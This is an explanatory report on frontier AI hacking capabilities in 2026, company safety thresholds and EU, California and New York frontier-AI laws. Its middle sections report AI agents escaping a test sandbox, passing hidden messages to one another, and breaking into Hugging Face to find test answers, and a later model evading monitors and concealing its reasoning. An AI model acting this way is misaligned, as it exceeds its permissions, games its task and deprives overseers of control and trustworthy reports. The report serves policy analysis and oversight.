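Testers can measure a model's hacking ability more directly than how much it would help someone build a biological weapon. They give the model a copy of a real program that has a flaw and see whether it can break in, which takes no laboratory or volunteers. In 2026 the best models became so good at this that two companies held them back. Anthropic did so in April, although it had no threshold for hacking. OpenAI had one and applied it in August, a few weeks after another of its models had broken into a real company's systems during a test.

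### Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Instead, the company gave it to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had anything as good.

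Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, although it resembles an if-then commitment. Version 3 of the policy, then in force, had no threshold for cyberattack. It set thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, for new ones, for automated research, and for sabotage by a model with wide access to an organisation's systems. The 2025 version had listed cyber operations among the abilities to investigate and suggested giving access to models with that ability in stages, but it named no level of ability at which the company had to stage access.

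Anthropic held back a model it could have sold, though no rule required it to. That speaks well of the people who decided. But nobody outside the company could have worked out in March what level of hacking ability would lead Anthropic to withhold a model, so nobody could have accused it of violating its own threshold if it had released this one in April.

In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. A forecast that extended the trend in earlier models' scores would have predicted this level of exploitation ability around November 2026, so any safeguard timed to that forecast would have been about seven months late.

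The policy required Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a new model changed its risk analysis when it publicly deployed one significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report. It also had to publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. Staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February, and the first outside partners had it weeks before the announcement. Anthropic published the discussion on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began.

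One critic argued that Anthropic had probably missed the first deadline and possibly the second. Another reader replied that "public deployment" naturally means a release that any member of the public can use, and Mythos Preview never had one. But Anthropic seemed to treat the limited release as a public deployment when it explained why it was publishing the discussion. The complaint about internal use is weaker, because the 30 days run from Anthropic's own determination and the policy set no date by which the company had to make one.

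Publishing an analysis a few weeks late did no visible harm. A more worrying problem is that the rules covered models used internally and models released publicly, but did not clearly cover models available to only a few dozen organisations. Companies are most likely to release a dangerous model in this limited way.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI had a threshold for hacking in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which covers three "tracked categories" of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it can measure the capability and describe a plausible path from the capability to severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

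Each category has two levels, High and Critical. A model rated High makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it. A model rated Critical creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. Protection during development matters more for hacking than for biology, because a model that can break into computers already runs on one and could attack others from there, whereas making a virus still requires a person to do the physical work.

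In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It can reach Critical in either of two ways:

- Equipped with tools, it can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems in the real world, without human help. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, and an exploit is a working way to take advantage of a flaw.
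- Given only a broad goal, it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework doesn't list those safeguards, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. The critique also called the Critical threshold for hacking extremely high and the High threshold vague. A model might make human hackers far more effective without "automating" anything, and so stay below High.

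If OpenAI uses a model internally on a large scale and that model has reached the High level for hacking, it must protect itself against misalignment, meaning the model acting against its developers' intentions. The other two categories don't require this safeguard at the High level. OpenAI's reason was that a model that can hack and work alone for long periods might get past the sandboxes (sealed-off test computers) and monitors used to control every other danger. Fifteen months after OpenAI wrote this, one of its models got out of a sandbox and attacked another company.

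In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of skipping its protections against misalignment. OpenAI replied that those protections applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it could do.

### The Hugging Face breach

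The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It ran the tests in a sandbox and reduced the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got out of the sandbox and onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol, which had just gone on sale, also took part. OpenAI ran many copies of the models as agents, each using software tools to work on a task. The copies were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to leave one another messages and began to share discoveries and divide up the work. They ran commands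 on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data.

Impossible tasks seem to have caused much of this. The 898 tasks included 198 (about 22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, but these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. The agents rarely gave up, and some turned to riskier methods as they worked longer.

The table sets the main dates of the summer against the day the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

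| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | about 45 before |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the test continue | 14 before |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident and closes some gaps, after which testing resumes | 6 before |
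| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | 5 after |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents | 8 after |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible | 10 after |
| 7 August | OpenAI says it can't rule out that Astra, another model, is Critical | 27 after |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a training pause and a hold on its largest run | 38 after |
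| 28 August | The large run restarts | 48 after |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical | 52 after |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra | 54 after |

OpenAI had more than six weeks of lead time and didn't use it. The alert on 27 June was the clearest warning. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), responders traced suspicious activity to agents that were using their message board to move through the network, and on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. The people who handled the July incident didn't know how much the agents were communicating, although another team had seen some of it in May.

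None of these signs was a trigger under the Preparedness Framework, because its thresholds describe what a model can do and the signs concerned how models were already behaving. If a rule had required staff to stop any test in which a model reached the internet without permission, they could have applied it without judging the model's capabilities.

OpenAI's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of misconduct, were not running on these tests. The company later estimated that its newer monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Constantin reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said nobody had switched monitoring on for this model because the company underestimated what the model could do. Monitoring could have shown the company that its estimate was wrong.

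### How had OpenAI rated the model?

OpenAI had given GPT-5.6 Sol a rating of High. On 21 July it described the research model that did most of the damage as even more capable, but it does not appear to have published any rating for that model.

Four days after that disclosure, Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models ...*, put the question to OpenAI, which did not answer it but promised a technical report. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said the internal model looked "awfully like" it met the Critical definition. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, thought so too on a plain reading, but conceded that the wording was open to dispute because, for instance, the flaws the agents used might not cover "all severity levels".

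The breach is weak evidence for the first half of the definition, which requires exploits in many critical systems, but much better evidence for the second half. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face or showed them how. To reach their goal of solving the test, they devised and carried out an attack over several days on a company that presumably had professional defences. Calvin and Johnson have the stronger argument here. OpenAI could answer that many agents pooled their efforts, so the attack shows what a group could do and not what one copy could, but anyone can run many copies of a model, and an attacker would.

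It is less clear that the framework obliged OpenAI to rate the model before the test. The framework covers models the company plans to release and internal agents that substantially extend the frontier of capability. OpenAI called this research model more capable than its newest product, so it seems to fit the second description. But the company had to test the model to find out how capable it was, and the break-in happened during that kind of test.

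Virologists who do gain-of-function experiments face the same difficulty, so they choose the containment before the experiment, based on the worst result they think plausible. OpenAI instead based its containment on what it expected the model to do.

### The doubt about Astra

On the night of 6 August, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Like Anthropic with its biology threshold in 2025, OpenAI acted without first establishing that its model had reached the threshold.

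OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and tests, and said it would ask government agencies and safety organisations to test it. It also told the White House it planned to delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing the release of a model because of its hacking capabilities.

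The halt was only partial, since work that met the new rules could go on. The framework's wording probably allows this, because it requires a halt only until OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards, and the company could argue that it did so in the same announcement. A requirement to have safeguards "put in place" would have been much harder to satisfy so quickly.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, gave a fuller account. The company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff did smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and the new safeguards. Many other experiments were also waiting until engineers could move them to more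 secure systems.

The new monitoring starts with small detectors that check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of an important security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, by contrast, staff had let a suspicious test continue because they saw no need to stop it.

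OpenAI estimated that monitoring requires extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run. If those models occupy 1,000 chips, monitoring takes about 200 more. The estimate excludes work that OpenAI leaves unmonitored, and the figure varies a good deal by type of work. Still, few AI safeguards have a published estimate of the resources they require, and this one is high enough that a company in a close race would be tempted to cut back on monitoring.

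Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's example that month. It argued that its guardrails already prevented the misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The claim was bold because Anthropic had disclosed in July that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during badly configured tests (Constantin).

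### Releasing a model rated Critical

By 1 September OpenAI was no longer in doubt, and it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model it had rated as meeting the Critical threshold. The rating came only about seven months after OpenAI first treated a model as High.

The evidence came from automated tests and expert-led trials. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that asks a model to build exploits for known flaws. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI assembled 20 serious ones made public more recently. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In the expert-led trials, it discovered unknown flaws in a web browser and an operating system, both well defended, and turned them into working attacks.

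This finding is much firmer than any that a company has published about biological weapons, because testers watched the model succeed against real software instead of inferring from an exam what it might do in practice. The finding fits the wording about "all severity levels" and "many" systems less exactly, since a browser and an operating system are only two targets, but OpenAI was right not to wait for more.

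Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, having judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It relied on several protections:

- OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests more firmly. On a set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one prompt in twelve still got through, which left the rest to separate filters.
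- The company applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.
- Only a small group of testers got the most advanced hacking features at first, with wider access for defenders to follow.
- Monitors watch the public version whenever it uses tools, and can stop it partway through a task.
- Inside the company, OpenAI encrypts saved copies of the model, and staff can't use a new version until it has passed tests of its behaviour.

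OpenAI warned that these protections might interrupt harmless work, including tasks unrelated to security, and acknowledged that they would delay some people trying to fix flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

To check for a repeat of July, OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. On 9 September, OpenAI added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of failures in its tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable everywhere. Astra may also behave better when it detects signs of testing.

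A more troubling result in the system card is that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI's evidence comes largely from tests of this kind, so it gives little indication of how often Astra would try this unprompted. But the monitors are the main backup if the model's training fails, and they work less well on Astra than on the model before it.

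OpenAI released Astra 27 days after saying it could not rule out Critical capability. The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but gives no measure of what is sufficient, so an outsider can't tell whether 27 days was enough or whether any result would have led OpenAI to withhold the model permanently.

OpenAI was meanwhile rewriting the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, models were by then approaching or reaching critical levels that had been only hypothetical when the framework was written. OpenAI had also dissolved its preparedness team in July, a step it described as streamlining (Constantin). It released Astra under the old framework. In November a spokesperson said OpenAI had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, but it is unclear whether these are the promised rewrite.

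### Did the threshold work?

OpenAI can reasonably argue that its threshold worked. The company had defined in advance what would make a model's hacking ability dangerous. When tests suggested that Astra might meet that definition, OpenAI said so within a day, restricted its own work on the model and delayed the release, all before Astra was known to have harmed anyone. A company without a written definition might have spent August debating whether the results were alarming.

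An obvious objection is that a different model had already done harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face nearly four weeks before the company announced its doubts about Astra, and the threshold had not caught the model responsible. Astra had no part in that breach, but a separate internal model from the same family, with different later training, misbehaved on 19 July by gaining administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems (OpenAI).

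OpenAI's statements show which measures resulted from the breach and which from the threshold. The company wrote on 1 September that the two-week training pause followed the Hugging Face incident. Immediately after the incident, it had also cut off many research models from tools and the internet. Staff must monitor training and tests for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High. Because of the Astra decision, OpenAI extended that monitoring to all of Astra's other work with tools, tightened security and slowed the release.

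Training stopped mainly because of the breach, not the threshold. The threshold probably did shape how OpenAI released Astra. Without those protections, a public version would have let anyone use a model that was very capable at hacking.

The harm was small by the framework's own standard, which measures severe harm in thousands of deaths and hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In that sense the July incident did not test the threshold for severe harm, and OpenAI got what it called a "warning shot". But OpenAI was lucky that the agents were trying to get the answers to a test, because the same skills would have worked just as well for a more harmful goal.

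The most useful change since then is the monitoring rule for models at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above. It compares new models with one the company already knows, so nobody has to establish first whether a new model is Critical. The rule will cover a good deal of harmless work, and the 20% overhead applies to all of it. That overhead is justified because the rule protects the tests themselves, which a trigger that depends on their results can't do.

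### The models that stay inside

The Hugging Face breach showed that an unreleased model can harm outsiders. By November, concern about unreleased models had grown. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, that these had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed they could be released safely.

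Mills's sources are anonymous, and "many employees" could mean dozens or thousands. But some of the evidence for stronger internal models is public. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been unable to prove for more than 150 years. In the replies Mills quoted, neither company disputed the main point.

Some of the employees thought researchers could solve the control problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Another proposal was to keep the strongest models inside the companies and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics.

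Keeping a model internal protects against misuse by customers, which is the purpose of most of Astra's safeguards. It does not stop a model from escaping on its own, and it may increase that danger if staff become less careful because no release is planned. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

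Anthropic's pause on general releases, announced six days after Mills's article, therefore does not reduce this part of the hazard, because the company is still developing new models. OpenAI's Critical level at least applies during development. Google DeepMind's policy fixes only one full assessment in advance, before external release, so a model kept inside the company never undergoes it.

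## Laws on frontier AI in the European Union, California and New York

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because no outsider could enforce it. Laws in the EU, California and New York now make parts of AI companies' safety policies compulsory. The laws cover much the same dangers as the policies, including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape human control. Nobody has a test that reliably shows when a model becomes dangerous in these ways, so the laws don't include one.

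Legislators decided which companies have duties based on the computing power used to train a model, which a developer can calculate. They then required those companies to write down which capabilities they would treat as dangerous, how they test for them, and what they will do when a model has them.

### Three laws and their amendments

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", meaning that their advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, which is left to the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined in July 2025.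 Under *Article 55* of the Act, a company that doesn't follow the Code must show the European Commission another adequate way of complying.

In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed several deadlines in the EU AI Act but left the duties for general-purpose models in place, according to the National Law Review. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, gained its full powers to investigate and enforce on 2 August (FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation).

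California's governor signed *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, as the law firm Goodwin notes in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

New York also made its law less strict. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after legislators agreed to change it. She complained that it imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, in the New York State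 Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced most of the text with text from California's law and removed the ban. Hochul signed them in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU AI Act and Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above which the rules apply | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Safety framework | Full copy to the AI Office | Published | Published, and "in detail" |
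| Risk tiers | Required, with safeguards for each | Company describes its own thresholds; tiers are optional | Same as California |
| Forecast of when a model will pass the next tier | Required | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Internal use | Tests throughout development | Risk summary every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the company sets | Risk summary every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to |
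| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### Working out which law applies

A developer can estimate a model's training compute by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (the words and pieces of words it trains on), and then by six. The factor is six because, for each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

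Suppose a company plans to train a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text. Training would take 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations. This is above the EU's threshold, but reaching the threshold in California and New York would take about 5.6 times as many operations.

The total number of parameters can be misleading because many recent models use only some of them for each token, and the formula counts only those. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^24 operations. That is below both thresholds, although the model is five times the size of the first one.

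California and New York also set a revenue threshold. Only a company that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year has to publish a safety framework. A new company with billions from investors but hardly any sales could train the world's most capable model without publishing one, though it would still have to report incidents and publish a basic description of each model it released.

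### Is computing power a good proxy?

A fixed threshold for training compute becomes less effective as training methods improve. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, algorithms become three times as efficient. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10^24 next year and 1.1 × 10^24 the year after. A developer could then train an equally dangerous model with about one-ninth of the compute set by the EU's threshold.

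The threshold also covers a growing number of models that are far from the frontier, because many companies can now afford 10^25 operations. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. These two problems call for opposite corrections, as the law firm Pinsent Masons pointed out when discussing DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for training strong models cheaply. The Commission could raise the threshold to spare companies paperwork or lower it because developers now need less computing power, but no single threshold can solve both problems.

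The state laws count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the threshold of 10^26 operations, which partly accounts for improvements after the initial training. But a model can also do better by working longer on each question, and none of the thresholds includes the computing power the model uses to answer.

The main defence of using training compute as a proxy is that a company can work it out before the model exists, whereas capability can't be tested until afterwards. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the threshold, which may be long before training ends. California also wants definitions that companies can apply before they start training and that outsiders can check. It is harder for a company to dispute how many chips it ran, and for how long, than to dispute what a biology test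 means.

Mistakes also have fairly minor consequences, because crossing the threshold only means that somebody has to look for dangers. It doesn't stop a company from doing anything. In the EU, officials can correct mistakes in both directions. A developer can argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a smaller model that it considers just as capable. The state laws have no such exceptions. California's Department of Technology must send the legislature recommended updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can't make the changes itself.

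The EU's design is better in principle, but the Commission has been slow to use it. *Article 51* requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. In July 2025, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold, and Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). The Commission describes the threshold as "currently under review" in *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The consolidated text of July 2026 still set it at 10^25.

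### Duties that start before the danger

The Code names four dangers that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For these, a company must set tiers of risk and describe the safeguards each tier would require. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the company decides how much risk is acceptable, but it must define the tiers in advance and in measurable terms.

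The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. It can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, but it must explain its assumptions. For example, a company whose best model is at its second tier for cyberattacks might forecast a 30% chance of reaching the third within six months and a 70% chance within a year. If the safeguards for the third tier take nine months to build, the AI Office can see that the company should already have started building them.

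Of the three laws, only this one requires a company to estimate its own lead time. The estimates may be poor, as Anthropic's trouble with its six-fold buffer suggests. But officials can compare even a rough estimate with the company's plans for safeguards, and they will have a record if a company is repeatedly too optimistic. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) includes a section for these estimates, which companies can copy and fill in.

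Samwald and colleagues justify this sort of planning with the precautionary principle. When there is too little scientific data for a complete assessment, companies are supposed to consider the direction of research when they identify risks. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require less. A company in California has to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds, but it can cover only the levels that interest it now.

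### What counts as an incident

California and New York share a narrow definition of a critical safety incident. It covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model, if either injures or kills someone. It covers harm from a catastrophe, which the laws define as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

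The Hugging Face break-in probably met none of the conditions that depend on harm. It might have met the last condition, since it happened during a test of hacking, not of deception, but it is debatable whether the agents deceived OpenAI or merely evaded it. OpenAI therefore may not have had to report the clearest warning of the year to California. A law meant to give notice of new dangers should cover near misses, because they leave time to act.

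New York's deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's. A company that discovers an incident on 1 March must report it to California's Office of Emergency Services by 16 March, but to New York by 4 March. New York's deadline starts to run as soon as the company has good reason to believe that an incident has happened, so the company can't wait to finish its own investigation before reporting.

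### Models that companies keep for themselves

All three sets of rules apply, to different degrees, to models that are never released to the public. In California and New York, a large developer's framework has to cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. The developer also sends the state regular summaries of any assessments of these risks. This information may be the most useful thing the state laws provide, since few outsiders had it before and unreleased models caused much of the concern over the past year.

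According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the AI Act exempts some models that a company uses only for its own internal work, but not those with systemic risk. Signatories of the Code must run quick tests throughout development at points they set in advance, such as after a certain amount of training or when more people get access. Bad results can lead to a full assessment. But a full assessment is guaranteed only before a model goes on the market, so a model that is never put on the market may never get one.

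### Can a regulator reject a company's threshold?

In the European Union, California and New York, developers set their own capability thresholds. No California official has the power to tell a company that its threshold is too high. The state's attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework, fails to publish one or makes misleading statements about it, but has few grounds to sue a company that follows a weak framework.

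New York has created an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the RAISE Act, funded by fees from large developers. The office can write regulations and require more reporting. Those powers could make a careless threshold harder for a company to defend, but the law does not expressly let the office replace a company's threshold.

The Commission has more power. If an evaluation of a model raises serious concerns about systemic risk, the Commission can request safeguards under Article 93, including safeguards that the company's own tiers don't require. It can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a company that refuses. The Commission sees companies' frameworks without redactions, but it doesn't approve them before use and can't rewrite their tiers. Following the Code is not conclusive proof that a company has complied with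 the Act.

A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in the EU, but $1 million per violation in California, which is 0.005% of its turnover.

### Enforcement and the federal challenge

No fine under the AI Act's rules for these models or under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026. The AI Office had held its full powers for only four months by then, and the RAISE Act was not yet in force. The best-known complaint under SB 53 is the Midas Project's accusation about GPT-5.3-Codex, which depended on how OpenAI's own framework was interpreted. Such disputes are likely when a company writes the rules it must follow, because it can interpret vague wording in its own favour.

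The state laws also face opposition from the federal government. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the agencies would have to win in court or Congress would have to act. Congress had still not regulated AI in November 2026, though the Democrats who had just won control of it were calling for rules (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

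### Company policies turned into law

Williams and Freund describe the companies' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for all three sets of rules. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers already published frameworks, and said the problem was that not all of them reported enough or did so consistently.

One obvious criticism is that such a law only requires companies to keep doing what they were already doing. It might also lead them to promise less, since a broken promise can now result in a fine. Williams and Freund mention that Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. With an arrangement like this, a company could keep its more ambitious promises in a document that the law doesn't enforce. SB 53 also allows a company to weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days,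 which Anthropic did anyway when it dropped the pause.

Supporters reply that disclosure builds the evidence for stricter rules. After a few years of receiving incident reports and risk summaries, officials will know much more about what to require, and a legislature can then replace companies' thresholds with thresholds set in law. SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing these risks if they report a serious danger, so the state doesn't have to rely only on what executives choose to tell it.

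This reply is fair, but much of the evidence will not be public. Both states exempt the risk summaries and incident reports from their public records laws. California will publish only anonymised totals, starting in January 2027, and New York's first report is due a year later. The laws cover so few companies and define an incident so narrowly that the totals could easily be close to zero. Legislators would learn more if the states also collected reports of near misses and published enough about each one for outside researchers to study it.

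### The lawsuit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or releasing new models (Swenson), which none of these laws does. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, a general law against unlawful and unfair business practices, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The practices they call unlawful include letting AI systems improve themselves and trying to build superintelligence. As of the day after the filing, no court had ruled and none of the companies had responded.

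The plaintiffs point to recent cyberattacks by AI systems, but much of their case rests on what the companies' own leaders have said about the danger. The plaintiffs argue, in effect, that if nobody can measure the hazard, a court should believe the people building the systems, which is an unusual way to deal with missing measurements. Those people have the best access to the evidence, and they have commercial reasons to understate the danger.

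The case still faces serious obstacles. An executive's statement that AI might destroy humanity is a prediction, and a judge may want firmer evidence before halting an industry. Private plaintiffs under this law normally have to show that they have lost money or property. An order against five companies would also leave their competitors free to continue. However, the companies can't defend themselves simply by saying that they obey SB 53, because its duties add to those in other laws.

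If courts treat a public warning as an admission, executives will have a reason to stop giving warnings, and regulators who depend on companies to describe their own risks might learn less. California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but executives could still say nothing outside the required reports.

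## The argument that triggers fire too late

The nonprofits suing the AI companies want a court to stop development now, without waiting for a test that shows a model to be dangerous. RAND similarly warns governments not to wait for signs that somebody is about to make mirror bacteria. Both worry that if a rule takes effect only after someone demonstrates a capability, too little time will remain to put protections in place. Whether they are right depends on three lengths of time, so the answer can differ by technology or safeguard.

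### The lead-time condition

A trigger works only if this condition holds:

lead time > detection time + preparation time

Lead time here is the time between a system reaching the trigger level, whether or not anyone has noticed, and harm becoming possible. Detection time also starts when the system reaches that level, and ends when somebody with authority accepts that it has. It includes the wait for the next test, the test itself and any argument about the result. Preparation time is how long it then takes to get the safeguards working, excluding any work finished beforehand.

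Suppose a model reaches the trigger level on 1 January and could help someone cause serious harm from 1 October. The lead time is nine months. If testers need three months to confirm the crossing and engineers need another five to build the safeguards, protection is ready on 1 September, with a month to spare. Changing any one of these figures can break the condition:

- If the technology advances twice as fast, harm becomes possible after four and a half months, and the safeguards are three and a half months late.
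- If testing takes six months, they are two months late.
- If the safeguards take a year to build, they are six months late.

AI development has sped up, as METR found at Anthropic, and testing has become harder. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes research tasks that METR designed to take a human expert eight hours. AI models already did about as well on them as people do in their first two hours. Painter, METR's policy director, expected even tests like these, which can take months to design, to become too easy for models. Testers would then have no task left that a model fails, so they couldn't easily show that it falls short of a threshold.

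A trigger set at the dangerous capability itself leaves no lead time for putting safeguards in place. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes this criticism of a rule that halts development only once a model passes a critical threshold. Under such a rule, a company can have a critically dangerous model before it has adequate safeguards, and the model may be dangerous for some time before anyone detects it. The paper calls for a credible plan to pause earlier.

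### How long a six-fold buffer lasts

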